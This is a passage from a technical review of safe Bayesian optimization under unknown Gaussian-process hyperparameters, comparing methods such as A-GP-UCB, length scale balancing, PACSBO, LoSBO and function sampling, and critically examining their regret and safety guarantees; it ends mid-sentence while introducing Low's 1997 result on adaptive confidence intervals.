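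3. Compute the band from these values and all the data so far.
4. Measure at the setting with the highest upper edge.

The default $\ell_0$ is the width of the domain, and the default $B_0$ is 1. The factor $b(t)$ allows for an initial norm bound that was too small. Shortening the lengthscale can increase the function's norm, as Bull's lemma describes, so without the factor $g(t)^d$ a function that had entered the class could later leave it.

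Let $t_0$ be the first round by which both the lengthscale and the norm bound have grown enough for the class to contain $f$. If $\ell$ and $B$ are the true values, then

$$t_0 = \max\left\{ g^{-1}\!\left(\max_i \frac{\ell_{0,i}}{\ell_i}\right),\ b^{-1}\!\left(\frac{B}{B_0}\right)\right\},$$

and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret satisfies

$$R_T \le 2B\,t_0 + \beta_T\sqrt{C\,T\,I_T}.$$

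Here $I_T$ is the information that the measurements yield about the function under the current lengthscale, and $C$ depends only on the noise.

The first part bounds the regret from the rounds before $t_0$, when the bands may be invalid. With unit signal variance, $f$ stays between $-B$ and $B$, so the regret in each of these rounds is at most $2B$. The second part is the standard GP-UCB bound for the remaining rounds, when the bands are valid.

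The first part can last a long time. Berkenkamp and colleagues give $g(t) = b(t) = \log t$ as a choice that guarantees that the average regret vanishes. With $\ell_0 = 1$ and a true lengthscale of 0.2, the model's lengthscale is short enough after 148 rounds. If the true lengthscale is 0.1, it takes about 22,000 rounds. A faster schedule shortens this period but makes the second part larger, because a richer class requires more exploration. If the schedule is too fast, the bound no longer guarantees vanishing average regret.

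In practice, Berkenkamp and colleagues have the user choose a reference curve such as $t^{0.9}$, and the algorithm enlarges the class when the regret it estimates from the data falls below the curve. They also combine this schedule with ordinary lengthscale estimation, for example by using the shorter of the estimate and $\ell_0/g(t)$.

One test used the almost linear function with one bump described earlier. When the lengthscales were sampled from the posterior, they were about twice the true value, and the search stayed at a local maximum. A-GP-UCB found settings close to the best, but with more regret than GP-UCB had with the true hyperparameters. In another test, GP-UCB had the correct lengthscale but a norm bound of 0.25, when the true norm was 4, and it failed to converge. A-GP-UCB converged from the same norm bound, even though its initial lengthscale was also ten times too long.

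### Length scale balancing

A-GP-UCB keeps shortening the lengthscale even after the model class contains the function. Ziomek and colleagues object that this causes needless exploration, since the algorithm never goes back to a longer lengthscale that was working well. Their alternative, length scale balancing, adds shorter lengthscales over time but keeps the longer ones available.

The candidate lengthscales are $\ell_0 e^{-i/d}$ for $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, and the growth function $g(t)$ determines how many are in use. Each candidate is assigned the regret bound that GP-UCB would have if that lengthscale were correct. Each round has four steps.

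1. Select the candidate whose regret bound, given how often the algorithm has already used it, is smallest.
2. Measure at the setting where that candidate's upper edge is highest, and share the result with all candidates.
3. Drop any candidate that has underperformed by more than its own bands and the noise can explain.
4. Add the next shorter lengthscale if it is no shorter than $\ell_0/g(t)$. (The printed pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round.)

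Regret bounds grow faster for shorter lengthscales, so the algorithm uses those candidates less often. For the squared exponential kernel, ignoring logarithmic factors, each candidate gets about a seventh as many rounds as the next longer one. If a trial of a short lengthscale finds much better values, step 3 removes the longer ones. Otherwise, the search continues mostly with the longer ones.

In theory, length scale balancing has a much smaller regret bound than A-GP-UCB. A-GP-UCB's bound exceeds that of an algorithm that knows the best lengthscale by a factor of order $g(T)^d$, while the bound for length scale balancing exceeds it by a factor of order $d\log g(T)$. With two inputs and $g(T) = 10$, these expressions equal 100 and 4.6. An extended version of length scale balancing also handles an unknown norm bound, with a factor of $d\log g(T)\log b(T)$ instead of A-GP-UCB's $b(T)g(T)^d$.

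These factors leave out constants that can matter more than the logarithm. The full theorem adds $(\ell_0/\ell^*)^d\, d\log(\ell_0/\ell^*)$ to the term $d\log g(T)$, where $\ell^*$ is the best lengthscale. With one input dimension and an initial lengthscale ten times too long, this constant is 23. If $g(t) = \sqrt t$, the logarithmic term does not overtake it until round $10^{20}$.

### How the methods compared

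Ziomek and colleagues compared both growing methods with maximum likelihood and with MCMC sampling of the lengthscale. The last two columns give the average running time in seconds.

| Problem | Inputs | Runs | Result | Balancing | MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy function with a hidden peak | 1 | 20 | Both growing methods found the peak; A-GP-UCB had more cumulative regret | 442 | 1,653 |
| Michalewicz function | 5 | 10 | Balancing was best on both final and cumulative regret | 181 | 3,388 |
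| Crossed-barrel structure | 4 | 10 | Balancing did well; A-GP-UCB struggled; the other two got stuck | 48 | 471 |
| Nanoparticle synthesis | 5 | 20 | Both growing methods found good settings; the other two got stuck | 49 | 246 |

A further test ran the Michalewicz problem for 250 steps with $g(t)$ growing as $t^{0.25}$, $t^{0.5}$ and $t^{0.75}$. Length scale balancing settled on similar length scales each time, while A-GP-UCB's results depended heavily on the growth rate.

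The comparison somewhat disadvantages A-GP-UCB. Both methods used $g(t) = \max\{c, \sqrt t\}$, and $\sqrt t$ grows too fast for A-GP-UCB's guarantee to hold with any number of inputs. The constant $c$ was large enough to give length scale balancing at least five candidates from the start. With one input, the longest of five candidates is at least 55 times the shortest, so A-GP-UCB began the toy problem with a lengthscale at least 55 times shorter than the initial estimate. Still, a user who doesn't know the right schedule could easily make the same choice, and length scale balancing handled it.

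### Choosing among a fixed list of priors

If the user can list candidate priors and one of them is right, the model class does not need to grow. The user must then find a good setting without knowing which prior to use.

The elimination algorithm of Sandberg and Chehreghani draws one function from each remaining prior's posterior and measures at the setting where the highest value across these functions occurs. It then compares the measurement with the prediction of the prior whose function reached that value. The algorithm removes that prior if its accumulated prediction errors exceed a threshold.

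The paper proves that the right prior remains a candidate with high probability. However, its regret bound includes a term that is not itself bounded, which contains the standard deviation at the best setting under the right prior. If the algorithm never measures near that setting, the standard deviation stays large and the term grows in proportion to $T$. Of the paper's algorithms, only the posterior-sampling one described earlier has a proof that the average regret vanishes.

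The experiments show that elimination may achieve little. With six candidate kernels and 500 rounds, the elimination methods removed at most one kernel on average. They used the true kernel in about 17% of rounds, the same rate as picking at random, while posterior sampling used it in about 63%. An earlier elimination method, which takes the highest upper edge over all settings and priors, chose the roughest Matérn kernel in more than 96% of rounds because that kernel's bands were widest.

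Only the prior the algorithm has just used can fail the test, so a pessimistic prior may stay on the list because the algorithm never selects it. Sandberg and Chehreghani caution that the priors left on the list are not necessarily reasonable.

### Conditional value-at-risk

*Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Margraf, Hanselle et al., 2026) comes closer to a safety problem. Its objective $f(x,w)$ is a loss that depends on a design $x$ and on conditions $w$ that nobody controls after deployment, such as impurities in a chemical reactor. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of a design is its average loss in the worst cases, for instance the worst 5%.

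The algorithm starts with a finite list of candidate GPs, at least one of which must be correct. It picks the design and candidate with the lowest predicted CVaR, then finds the remaining candidate that predicts the highest CVaR for that design. It measures the design under the conditions where the gap between the second candidate's upper bound and the first candidate's lower bound is largest. It discards either candidate if that candidate's accumulated prediction errors are larger than its own bounds and the noise allow.

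Margraf and colleagues prove that the average regret in CVaR vanishes for common kernels that are smooth enough. With $m$ candidates, their bound is larger by a factor of order $m$ than the bound for an algorithm with the right GP. In a small test with one correct and two overly smooth candidates, their algorithm removed the wrong ones after a median of 4 and 13 rounds.

They also tuned a reactor whose loss included a large penalty for exceeding a safe temperature. The candidates underestimated the danger because they came from smaller reactors, which cool more easily. The algorithm still ended with the lowest CVaR regret of the methods they compared, although none of the candidates was guaranteed to be right.

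However, the caution applies mainly to the final recommendation. After the search, the algorithm recommends the tried design with the lowest CVaR under the most pessimistic surviving candidate. During the search, it tries the design that looks best under the most optimistic candidate. This is reasonable if the experiments are simulations and only the final design will be built. Even then, a low CVaR permits occasional disasters because it limits only an average.

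### Why vanishing regret does not give safety

A no-regret guarantee and a safety guarantee have different forms:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{R_T}{T} = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\big(f(x_t)\ge h \text{ for all } t\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

An algorithm can satisfy the first condition even if it crashes the robot in each of its first 148 experiments. It could also keep crashing the robot forever, as long as the crashes became rarer, for example 100 in the first 10,000 experiments and 1,000 in the first million.

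With a growing class, the bands may be invalid until round $t_0$, which the user can't know because it depends on the true lengthscale and norm. Length scale balancing has the same problem, and Ziomek and colleagues state that they can guarantee nothing about the regret before the first suitable candidate enters. The proofs count a regret of $2B$ for each round in this period, but accounting for the regret does not make an unsafe experiment acceptable.

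A confidence band that is too narrow makes GP-UCB explore too little, so it may miss a better setting. The same error makes SafeOpt certify too many settings as safe and explore too far. Starting SafeOpt with a long lengthscale and a small norm bound would therefore make it least cautious at the beginning, when it has the least data.

A fixed list avoids the wait for a suitable candidate, but the algorithm still rules out wrong candidates by acting on them. In the earlier example with a single measurement of 2, a lengthscale of 0.5 certified the setting at a distance of 0.2, with the lower edge of the band at 0.64. Suppose the true value there is −0.5, which is possible for a function of norm 3 with lengthscale 0.2. A measurement close to −0.5 would fall far outside the band and rule out the longer lengthscale at once, as intended, but the unsafe experiment would already have taken place.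 Smaller violations could go unnoticed for longer because noise can hide them.

If the norm bound never stops growing, the algorithm can also lose the ability to certify even the setting where it started, unless it takes more measurements nearby. It measured the value 2 there, and the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the lower edge falls below zero once the norm bound exceeds about 20. With $B_0 = 1$, one input and $g(t) = b(t) = \log t$, that happens in round 87. The original SafeOpt would avoid this because it never shrinks its safe set, but it would also keep every mistaken certificate from the early rounds.

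### What a safety version would need

A safe algorithm needs at least one correct candidate kernel, with a valid norm bound, before the first experiment that relies on a safety certificate. The user therefore still has to specify a range or list of candidates in advance, even if the algorithm enlarges the model class on a schedule.

The algorithm would also have to certify a setting as safe only if it counts as safe under every remaining candidate, and to test candidates only on measurements from such settings. The second requirement is easy to meet because every candidate predicts every measurement, so the algorithm can check all of them in each round without choosing settings based on any single candidate.

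The proof by Margraf and colleagues that a correct candidate stays on the list can be adapted to this rule. With high probability, that candidate's errors stay within its own bands plus an allowance for noise, wherever the measurements come from. The envelope over the remaining candidates is valid as long as the correct candidate is among them.

Such an algorithm might not explore much faster than the plain envelope, because the short lengthscales that restrict exploration most are again the hardest to rule out. Sandberg and Chehreghani's elimination methods removed few candidates even though they could measure anywhere.

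Methods that enlarge the model class may still be useful where performance and safety are separate functions. The user could bound the safety constraint by its worst case over a stated hyperparameter range, then choose among the certified settings by applying length scale balancing to the performance function. A wrong length scale for performance would then lead to a poor experiment but not an unsafe one. The published regret bounds would need a new proof here, because they assume that the algorithm can try any setting from the start.

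## Estimating the norm bound from data, or replacing it with another assumption

A user who is sure of the kernel still has to supply the norm bound $B$, which engineering knowledge rarely provides. The user can estimate $B$ from measurements or replace it with another assumption, such as a limit on how steeply the function can change. The norm estimates below all take the kernel as given, so a wrong lengthscale can still make them invalid.

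### PACSBO: simulating the unmeasured part of the function

Measurements alone give only a lower bound on the norm, since the function may be more complicated where it has not been measured. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) allows for this by simulating functions that agree with the data and computing their norms.

It builds each simulated function $g$ from $M$ weighted copies of the kernel, where $M$ is much larger than the number of measurements $N$.

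1. Centre the first $N$ copies on the tried settings and the others on random points of the domain.
2. Draw the weights of the randomly placed copies uniformly between $-\bar\alpha$ and $\bar\alpha$.
3. Choose the first $N$ weights so that $g$ passes through the measurements, up to noise.

The central assumption is that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of infinitely many functions made this way. The algorithm can draw only $q$ of them, but Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of $q$ bounded random numbers can stray from its long-run value. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true norm is therefore at most

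$$\frac1q\sum_{j=1}^q \|g_j\|_k + (r_{\max}-r_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2q}},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest norms that the procedure can produce. The probability refers only to the luck of the $q$ draws. If the assumption is wrong, drawing more functions doesn't help.

A neural network trained on SafeOpt runs with artificial functions of known norm gives a first estimate of $B$. PACSBO accepts this estimate if it is at least as large as the expression above. Otherwise, PACSBO draws more functions, which shrinks the expression's second term, and eventually multiplies the estimate by a safety factor.

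In an example with a true norm of 1, the value that the guess had to reach fell from 5.71 with five measurements to 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50. A short calculation shows where this drop comes from. For noise-free measurements, the average squared norm of the simulated functions is

$$\|\mu_N\|_k^2 + (M-N)\,\frac{\bar\alpha^2}{3}\,\overline{\sigma_N^2},$$

where $\mu_N$ is the GP mean and $\overline{\sigma_N^2}$ is the posterior variance averaged over the domain. The first term comes from the data. The second is the allowance for the unseen part, and the measured values don't affect it, because the posterior variance depends only on where the measurements are. The user sets its size through $M$ and $\bar\alpha$. PACSBO has thus exchanged a guess at $B$ for a guess at $M$ and $\bar\alpha$, although the allowance does shrink sensibly as measurements fill the domain.

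Tokmak and colleagues simulated PACSBO on a function of norm 2, using $M = 100$ and $\bar\alpha = 1$. By the formula, these values give simulated functions a typical norm of 5.8 before any data. PACSBO explored further than SafeOpt did with $B = 10$. They then set both parameters too low, with $\bar\alpha = 0.04$ for PACSBO and $B = 0.4$ for SafeOpt, and only SafeOpt made an unsafe experiment. But the typical simulated norm for PACSBO was then 0.23, so the theorem's assumption had very probably failed, and the neural network's guess must have kept the search safe. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee becomes trivial when $\bar\alpha$ is too small.

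They also tested PACSBO on a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a pendulum attached to its end. PACSBO tuned two of the controller's gains and made 15 measurements without a failure. The theorem covers only the norm estimate, and they left a safety proof for the whole search to later work.

### The 2025 successor: treating the true function as one more draw

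Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, simulate functions in the same way, but their algorithm sorts the functions' norms, discards some of the largest and returns the next one as $B$. They assume that, given the data, the true norm and the simulated norms are independent draws from the same distribution, which would make the true norm unlikely to be among the largest.

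Scenario theory, which studies how well a limit fitted to random samples holds for a new sample, determines how many norms the algorithm may discard. With $m$ simulated functions, it is the largest $r$ for which

$$P(X \le r) \le \kappa,$$

where $X$ counts the successes in $m$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $\gamma$. Here $\gamma$ is the acceptable probability that $B$ is too small, and $\kappa$ is the acceptable probability that the simulated functions are themselves an unlucky selection. With the paper's values of $m = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, the algorithm may discard about 78 norms. A neural network again supplies a starting value, but it can only raise the result and plays no part in the proof.

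The safety theorem combines this estimate with the usual band. With confidence at least $1-\kappa$, all experiments in a search are safe with probability at least $(1-\gamma)(1-\delta)$. For $\delta = 0.01$ this is 0.89, so up to about one search in nine could include an unsafe experiment even if everything works as stated.

The proof does not support the claim for every experiment, however. In the proof, the algorithm keeps the smallest estimate of $B$ so far, and this is too small if the estimate from any single round was too small. Over 30 rounds, failure probabilities of 0.1 add up to 3, so nothing guarantees that all the estimates hold together. Keeping the largest estimate would solve this, because a valid first estimate would then protect every later round, but $B$ could never fall as data arrived. (The printed pseudocode does keep the larger value. Since it starts from infinity, it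 would never return a finite bound.)

A user could instead divide $\gamma$ among the rounds. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, divide $\kappa$ this way, in a method that simulates only the noise and assumes a known norm. If a user divided $\gamma = 0.1$ according to their rule, round 30 would need about 68,000 simulated functions, even if the algorithm discarded none of them.

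The 2025 assumption is also more demanding in one respect, because it concerns the distribution from which the true function was drawn, whereas the 2024 inequality can hold for a single fixed function. Tokmak and colleagues prefer the new assumption because it states directly how the true function relates to the simulated ones. They concede that it puts them "essentially" in the Bayesian setting, since a user never has access to the true function's distribution and must approximate it.

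#### Local norms

Both algorithms also estimate norms on parts of the domain. A controller's performance often changes most abruptly where the system becomes unstable. For example, a deviation dies away if the system multiplies it by 0.9999 at every step, but grows without limit if the factor is 1.0001. A global norm reflects this jump even if the search stays far from it.

PACSBO uses the region enclosed by its samples and a slightly larger one. Its successor surrounds every sample with cubes of increasing width, estimates a norm in each, and picks its next experiment from the most uncertain candidates across the cubes. This lets the algorithm explore more boldly in smooth areas, and it can use a finer grid since it lays a separate one in each cube. But the theorem applies to each cube separately, so every additional cube adds another chance that an estimate fails.

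#### Simulators and the pendulum

In a direct test of the norm estimates, the algorithm underestimated the norm for only 2 of 200 random functions. The test was easy because the true norms lay between 1 and 10, while simulated functions with the settings $M = 500$ and $\bar\alpha = 1$ typically have a norm of 12.9 before any data are used.

For the robotics tests, Tokmak and colleagues trained a controller in each of six simulators, from a cart balancing a pole to a four-legged "ant", and then changed the physics, for instance by adding wind to a lunar lander. The algorithm had to adapt the controller safely by tuning between one and eight numbers that made up a constant correction to its actions. It improved performance in all six simulators without a safety violation. SafeOpt often violated safety with a small norm bound, and mostly explored little or stopped early with a large one.

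These results don't isolate the benefit of estimating $B$, because the successor also uses local cubes. In the two problems with six and eight parameters, SafeOpt hardly explored even with a small norm bound, because its grid had only eight and five points per dimension, respectively. The local cubes avoided that problem. On a one-dimensional function, the successor also explored less well without the cubes.

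On the Furuta pendulum, the algorithm tuned two controller gains over 30 iterations. It made only safe experiments and improved the controller significantly.

### Extrapolating the norm from ever denser points

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, estimate the norm of a fixed function without simulating other functions. Their method suits functions that a computer can evaluate exactly and safely, such as a model predictive controller. This controller solves an optimization problem at every step, which can be too slow for a fast system. An engineer can compute its output at many states in advance, fit a kernel model to those outputs, and use the model instead. The error bound for that model requires the norm of the original controller.

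The method uses the kernel interpolant $s_h$, the function of smallest norm that passes exactly through the computed values. The subscript $h$ is here the fill distance, the farthest that any point of the domain lies from its nearest sample. The interpolant and its error are orthogonal in the kernel's function space, so

$$\|f\|_k^2 = \|s_h\|_k^2 + \|f-s_h\|_k^2.$$

The user can compute the first term on the right. As the points become denser, the second term shrinks and the first rises towards the true value.

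To extrapolate, the user has to know how the second term shrinks. Wenzel and colleagues prove that it falls at least as fast as a power of $h$ if $f$ is smoother than the kernel's function space requires. Approximation theorists call this superconvergence. If the space has smoothness $\tau$, the norm of the error is at most a constant times $h^{(\vartheta-1)\tau}$, where $\vartheta$, between 1 and 2, measures the extra smoothness. At $\vartheta = 1$, $f$ has no extra smoothness and the exponent is zero, so the theorem gives no rate to extrapolate. The user needs to know only that $\vartheta$ exceeds 1, not its exact value.

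The first algorithm computes interpolants on several sets of points and fits the model

$$\|s_h\|_k^2 \approx c_1 - c_1' h^{\beta_1}$$

by least squares. Its estimate of the norm is $\sqrt{c_1}$, the value that the model predicts for infinitely dense points. If the squared norms were 9, 9.5 and 9.75 at fill distances of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, for instance, the fit would give $\beta_1 = 1$ and $c_1 = 10$, and the estimated norm would be 3.16.

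The second algorithm is meant to give an upper bound. It repeatedly adds points and records how much the interpolant changes each time, measured in the kernel's norm. These changes are orthogonal, so their squared norms add up. The algorithm fits a power law $c_2h^{\beta_2}$ to the changes and uses it to bound their sum, including changes from points not yet added.

Wenzel and colleagues tested both algorithms on functions whose norms they could calculate, using up to 513 points. The results for $\sin(2\pi x)$ were as follows.

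| Matérn kernel | True norm | First algorithm | Second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughest | 4.49880 | 4.49859 | 4.49873 |
| Middle | 21.19207 | 21.18989 | 21.28833 |
| Smoothest | 64.68946 | 64.73353 | 65.03068 |

The estimates are impressively accurate. The paper says that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound, but its result in the first row is slightly below the true norm. This shortfall hardly matters in practice, but it shows that the algorithm can underestimate the norm. Wenzel and colleagues describe both algorithms as partly heuristic. The convergence theorem is exact, but the fit assumes that a finite set of points already follows the limiting behaviour.

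In a control example, they estimated a norm of 45.96 for the predictive controller of a chemical reactor. They then fitted an interpolant to 50 random states, and the resulting error bound held at all $100^2$ points of a grid.

A safe search cannot use this method directly because it requires noise-free values on a dense grid over the whole domain, including any unsafe part. The grid also becomes impractically large in more than a few dimensions. The method excludes the squared exponential kernel, for which no one has yet proved an equally sharp link between a function's smoothness and the rate of convergence. It could still help a user who has a reliable simulator of the real system and good reason to think that both have similar norms.

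### LoSBO: safety from a slope limit and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues avoid the norm altogether in Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). The user supplies a slope limit, the Lipschitz constant $L$ that the original SafeOpt also used, and a number $E$ that the noise never exceeds in size. After measuring $y$ at setting $x$, the algorithm adds to the safe set every setting $x'$ with

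$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

where $h$ is again the safety threshold. The original SafeOpt used the lower edge of the GP band in place of $y - E$. The proof takes two steps. The true value at $x$ is at least $y - E$, and the function can fall by at most $L\,d(x,x')$ on the way to $x'$. If both limits are right and the starting settings are safe, every experiment is safe with certainty, however many rounds the search lasts.

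In the earlier example with a measurement of 2 and a threshold of 0, suppose $E = 0.2$. With $L = 5$, the algorithm certifies settings up to a distance of 0.36. A user who thinks the function could drop from 2 to 0 within a distance of 0.2 has to set $L$ to at least 10, which reduces the certified distance to at most 0.18.

LoSBO still fits a GP, but only to choose which certified setting to test next, so a wrong kernel may make the experiments uninformative but can't make them unsafe. The user can even adjust the multiplier during the search, whereas the same adjustment in SafeOpt could invalidate the certificates.

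The noise assumption is stricter than SafeOpt's. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so safety is no longer certain if the noise is really Gaussian. Fiedler and colleagues also advise some users to double $E$, which keeps the search further from the threshold. Otherwise, a safe setting close to the threshold can give a reading below it, and an operator may respond with a costly emergency stop.

SafeOpt's guarantee of coming close to the best reachable setting also no longer holds once safety is separated from the GP, because its proof relies on the GP band determining the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO could fail to explore properly on some contrived functions, though they never observed this. They argue that a user can correct poor exploration by adjusting the multiplier, which no longer affects safety.

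### Taking the band from sampled functions

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the unknown function is a sum of basis functions with random weights, instead of assuming a norm bound or a slope limit. The user chooses the basis functions and the distribution of the weights. The basis functions can be copies of a kernel, but they can also contain jumps, which no finite slope limit allows.

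To sample a function that fits the data, the algorithm draws a set of weights and a noise value for each measurement. It then changes the weights as little as possible so that the function passes through the measurements minus the drawn noise. After repeating this many times, it takes the smallest and largest sampled values at each setting as the edges of the band.

Scenario theory again gives the required number of samples. For one function on a grid of $G$ settings, the band consists of $2G$ numbers, and $m$ samples are enough if

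$$\sum_{i=0}^{2G-1}\binom{m}{i}\nu^i(1-\nu)^{m-i} \le \kappa.$$

Then, with confidence at least $1-\kappa$, the probability that another function from the same distribution leaves the band anywhere is at most $\nu$. In an example with 1,000 settings, $\nu = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.001$, this guarantee required 21,338 samples. Drawing so many also makes the band wide, because each extra sample can widen the band but never narrow it.

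But only 41 of those samples touched an edge of the band. A second version of the method therefore draws a smaller batch, counts the samples that determine the edges, and checks whether the batch was large enough for that count. If not, it draws a new and usually larger batch. In the same example, it stopped at a batch of 674 samples, of which 28 determined the band. It drew 1,877 samples across all batches, and the final band was narrower over most of the domain.

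The guarantee requires the true function, given the data, to have the same distribution as the samples. The samples' distribution generally differs from the posterior given by Bayes' rule. The two agree if the weights are independent normal variables with equal variance and the measurements have no noise. In other cases, Tokmak and colleagues treat the sampling procedure as the assumption. A user could therefore choose the correct prior and still not have the stated guarantee after seeing the data.

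The algorithm tuned two controller gains on a real Furuta pendulum, using a grid of 10,201 settings. The safety constraints required the arm to stay within 90° of its central position and the pendulum to stay within 45° of upright. Starting from one safe pair of gains, the algorithm ran for 20 iterations without violating either constraint. The pendulum swung much less under the final controller than under the first.

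This success is weak evidence for the assumed distribution, which the paper does not justify. The basis functions were Matérn kernels with a lengthscale of 0.01, and the weights had a standard deviation of 0.1. From these values, I calculate that the constraint functions should typically lie within about 0.16 of zero before any data are observed, yet the arm constraint as defined can reach 1.57.

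The safety theorem also covers only one round at a time. With $\nu = 0.1$, the allowed failure probabilities add up to 2 over 20 rounds, so the theorem gives no useful limit on the chance of an unsafe experiment during the search.

### Disagreements over which assumption a user can defend

Every one of these methods still depends on something that the user has to supply.

| Method | What the user supplies | What the guarantee covers |
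|---|---|---|
| PACSBO | Kernel, and $M$ and $\bar\alpha$ large enough for the average simulated norm to reach the true one | The norm estimate in one round |
| 2025 successor | Kernel, and a sampling distribution that matches the true function | Safety in all rounds as stated, but the proof supports only single rounds |
| Extrapolated norms | Kernel, extra smoothness, and exact values on a dense grid | The limiting behaviour, with no guarantee for a finite set of points |
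| LoSBO | $L$ and $E$ | Every experiment, with certainty |
| Function sampling | Basis functions, weight distribution and noise distribution | The band in one round, on average over functions |

The main objection to LoSBO is that users rarely know $L$ either. Tokmak and colleagues raised this in 2024 and added in 2025 that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a norm. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can at least interpret $L$, because it measures how sensitive the system is to a change in its settings, and control engineers have long worked with such limits.

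The reply is persuasive, because a norm bound implies a slope limit. For the squared exponential kernel with unit signal variance, a function of norm at most $B$ has a slope of at most $B/\ell$. Anyone who can defend $B = 3$ and a lengthscale of 0.2 can therefore defend a slope limit of $L = 15$, but knowing $L$ does not give a value for $B$. In the single-measurement example, with noise left out of both calculations, $L = 15$ certifies settings up to a distance of 0.13, and the GP band certifies them up to 0.12. The GP band becomes more useful once several measurements together determine the function's shape.

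Wenzel and colleagues, who include Fiedler, raise a different objection, that researchers have to combine slope limits with kernel methods case by case and lose much of the existing theory in doing so. LoSBO, for example, has no exploration guarantee.

They also object to methods that treat the function as random, because a control engineer usually faces one fixed system. In 2025, Tokmak and colleagues answered that a fixed $B$ also expresses prior knowledge, and that their estimate at least changes as data arrive. That is true, but it does not restore the worst-case guarantee. In their 2026 paper, Tokmak and colleagues largely accept the objection. They describe the guarantees of their earlier norm estimates as averages over functions, and present the loss of a worst-case guarantee as the trade-off for a more flexible model.

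Fiedler and colleagues also rule out estimating $L$ during a search with strict safety requirements, because the measurements needed for the estimate would already have to be safe. The same objection applies to estimating $B$ during the search, as PACSBO and its successor do.

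## Whether data from a safe region can justify the assumed range

Every method so far requires the user to assume something that the measurements do not supply, such as a lengthscale range, a hyperprior, a norm bound or a slope limit. Some methods then use measurements to narrow that assumption. Researchers disagree about how much the measurements can narrow it, especially when they all come from settings the algorithm has already certified as safe.

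### A peak that the measurements miss

Measurements can mislead, as they do for Berkenkamp and colleagues' almost linear function with one bump. Most of the measurements came from the straight part and made long lengthscales look so likely that even a band averaged over the hyperparameter posterior missed the bump.

Berkenkamp and colleagues attribute this to the GP model, and a better way of fitting the lengthscale would not help. When the kernel depends only on the difference between inputs, a typical draw from the GP varies at about the same rate everywhere. If the true function did too, measuring its rate of change in one place would be enough to know that rate everywhere. But the kernel's RKHS also contains functions that are nearly flat in one region and steep in another, and these are very improbable under the GP.

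A few measurements can make the posterior strongly favour one lengthscale over another. With unit signal variance and $\lambda = 0.01$, if two settings 0.2 apart both give a measurement of 2, the marginal likelihood is about three times as high for a lengthscale of 0.5 as for 0.2. With five such measurements spaced 0.2 apart, it is about 200 times as high. A user who started with even odds would then give the shorter lengthscale a probability of 0.5%, so a region containing 99% of the posterior could leave it out. But all five measurements come from a stretch 0.8 long, and they are evidence about the rest of the domain only if the function varies at the same rate there.

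### Refuting a norm bound and confirming one

Suppose the measurements are exact, and let $s$ be the function of smallest norm that passes through them. Any other candidate $f$ that fits the data equals $s + g$, where $g$ is zero at every measured setting. Because $s$ and $g$ are orthogonal, $\|f\|^2 = \|s\|^2 + \|g\|^2$, as in the method for extrapolating norms.

Multiplying $g$ by any factor leaves the measurements unchanged, so $f$ can have any norm from $\|s\|_k$ upwards. If $\|s\|_k$ is greater than $B$, the norm bound is false. If it is smaller, the data are consistent with a norm of $B$ but also with every larger norm. Wenzel and colleagues describe it as well known that finite data generally give only an underestimate of the norm.

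Data from a safe region can refute an assumed norm bound $B$. For example, if the lengthscale is 0.2, a function that equals 2 at five points spaced 0.2 apart must have a norm of at least 3.2. Observing these values without noise therefore rules out $B = 3$, but it does not show that $B = 4$ is enough.

With noise, the measurements still have the same distribution under $s$ and $s + g$, so no number of repeated measurements at the same settings can distinguish the two functions.

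The norm required for a hidden drop depends on where the drop is. If $g$ reaches $-c$ at a setting $x$, its norm is at least $c/\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation that the GP would have with noise-free measurements. With two measured settings 0.2 apart and a lengthscale of 0.2, $g$ must have a norm of at least 11.5 to reach −2 halfway between them, but only 2.7 to reach −2 at a distance of 0.2 beyond either one. A fairly loose norm bound can therefore exclude such drops between measurements, but excluding them just outside the measured region requires a much tighter bound.

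Squared exponential kernels are an exception in principle. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel showed that, for these kernels, restricting a function to an interval leaves its norm unchanged, so the function's values on a safe interval would determine its norm everywhere. But finding the norm this way would require exact values at infinitely many settings. With a Matérn kernel, the function could still drop outside the safe interval even if it were known exactly inside.

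### Measurements from inside the safe set

An ordinary optimizer can find a hidden peak by eventually measuring everywhere, which Berkenkamp and colleagues call the only solution. A safe algorithm can't measure everywhere, because if the constraint function drops below the threshold just beyond the safe set, measuring the drop means running an unsafe experiment.

The check on the lengthscale is also circular. The assumed lengthscale helps determine which settings count as safe, and only those settings provide data for checking it. Holding back some measurements to test the model's predictions doesn't avoid this, because those measurements also come from the safe set. The user can't settle the lengthscale in a separate tuning phase either, because, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, the safety requirements apply from the start.

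The safe region may also be unrepresentative. A controller's performance can change abruptly where the system becomes unstable, so a lengthscale estimated from measurements on the stable side may be longer than the function's lengthscale at the stability limit. Tokmak and colleagues estimate local norms because of such abrupt changes.

An algorithm that takes small steps will often get some warning before a large drop, because most functions start to slope downwards before they fall far. But how much warning it gets depends on how quickly the function can turn, which the lengthscale describes.

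### The limits on adaptive confidence bands

Statisticians found a similar limit in problems unrelated to safety. They wanted to use the data to choose the width of a confidence band, so that it would be narrow for smooth functions and wide for rough ones. They also wanted the band to be honest, meaning that one sample size gives the stated coverage for every function in the assumed class.

Low (1997), in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, proved that these two aims conflict. Low considered the problem of estimating a probability density at one point from $n$ independent observations, when the density's $k$-th derivative is at most $M$ in size. Any honest interval then has an expected length of at least the order of

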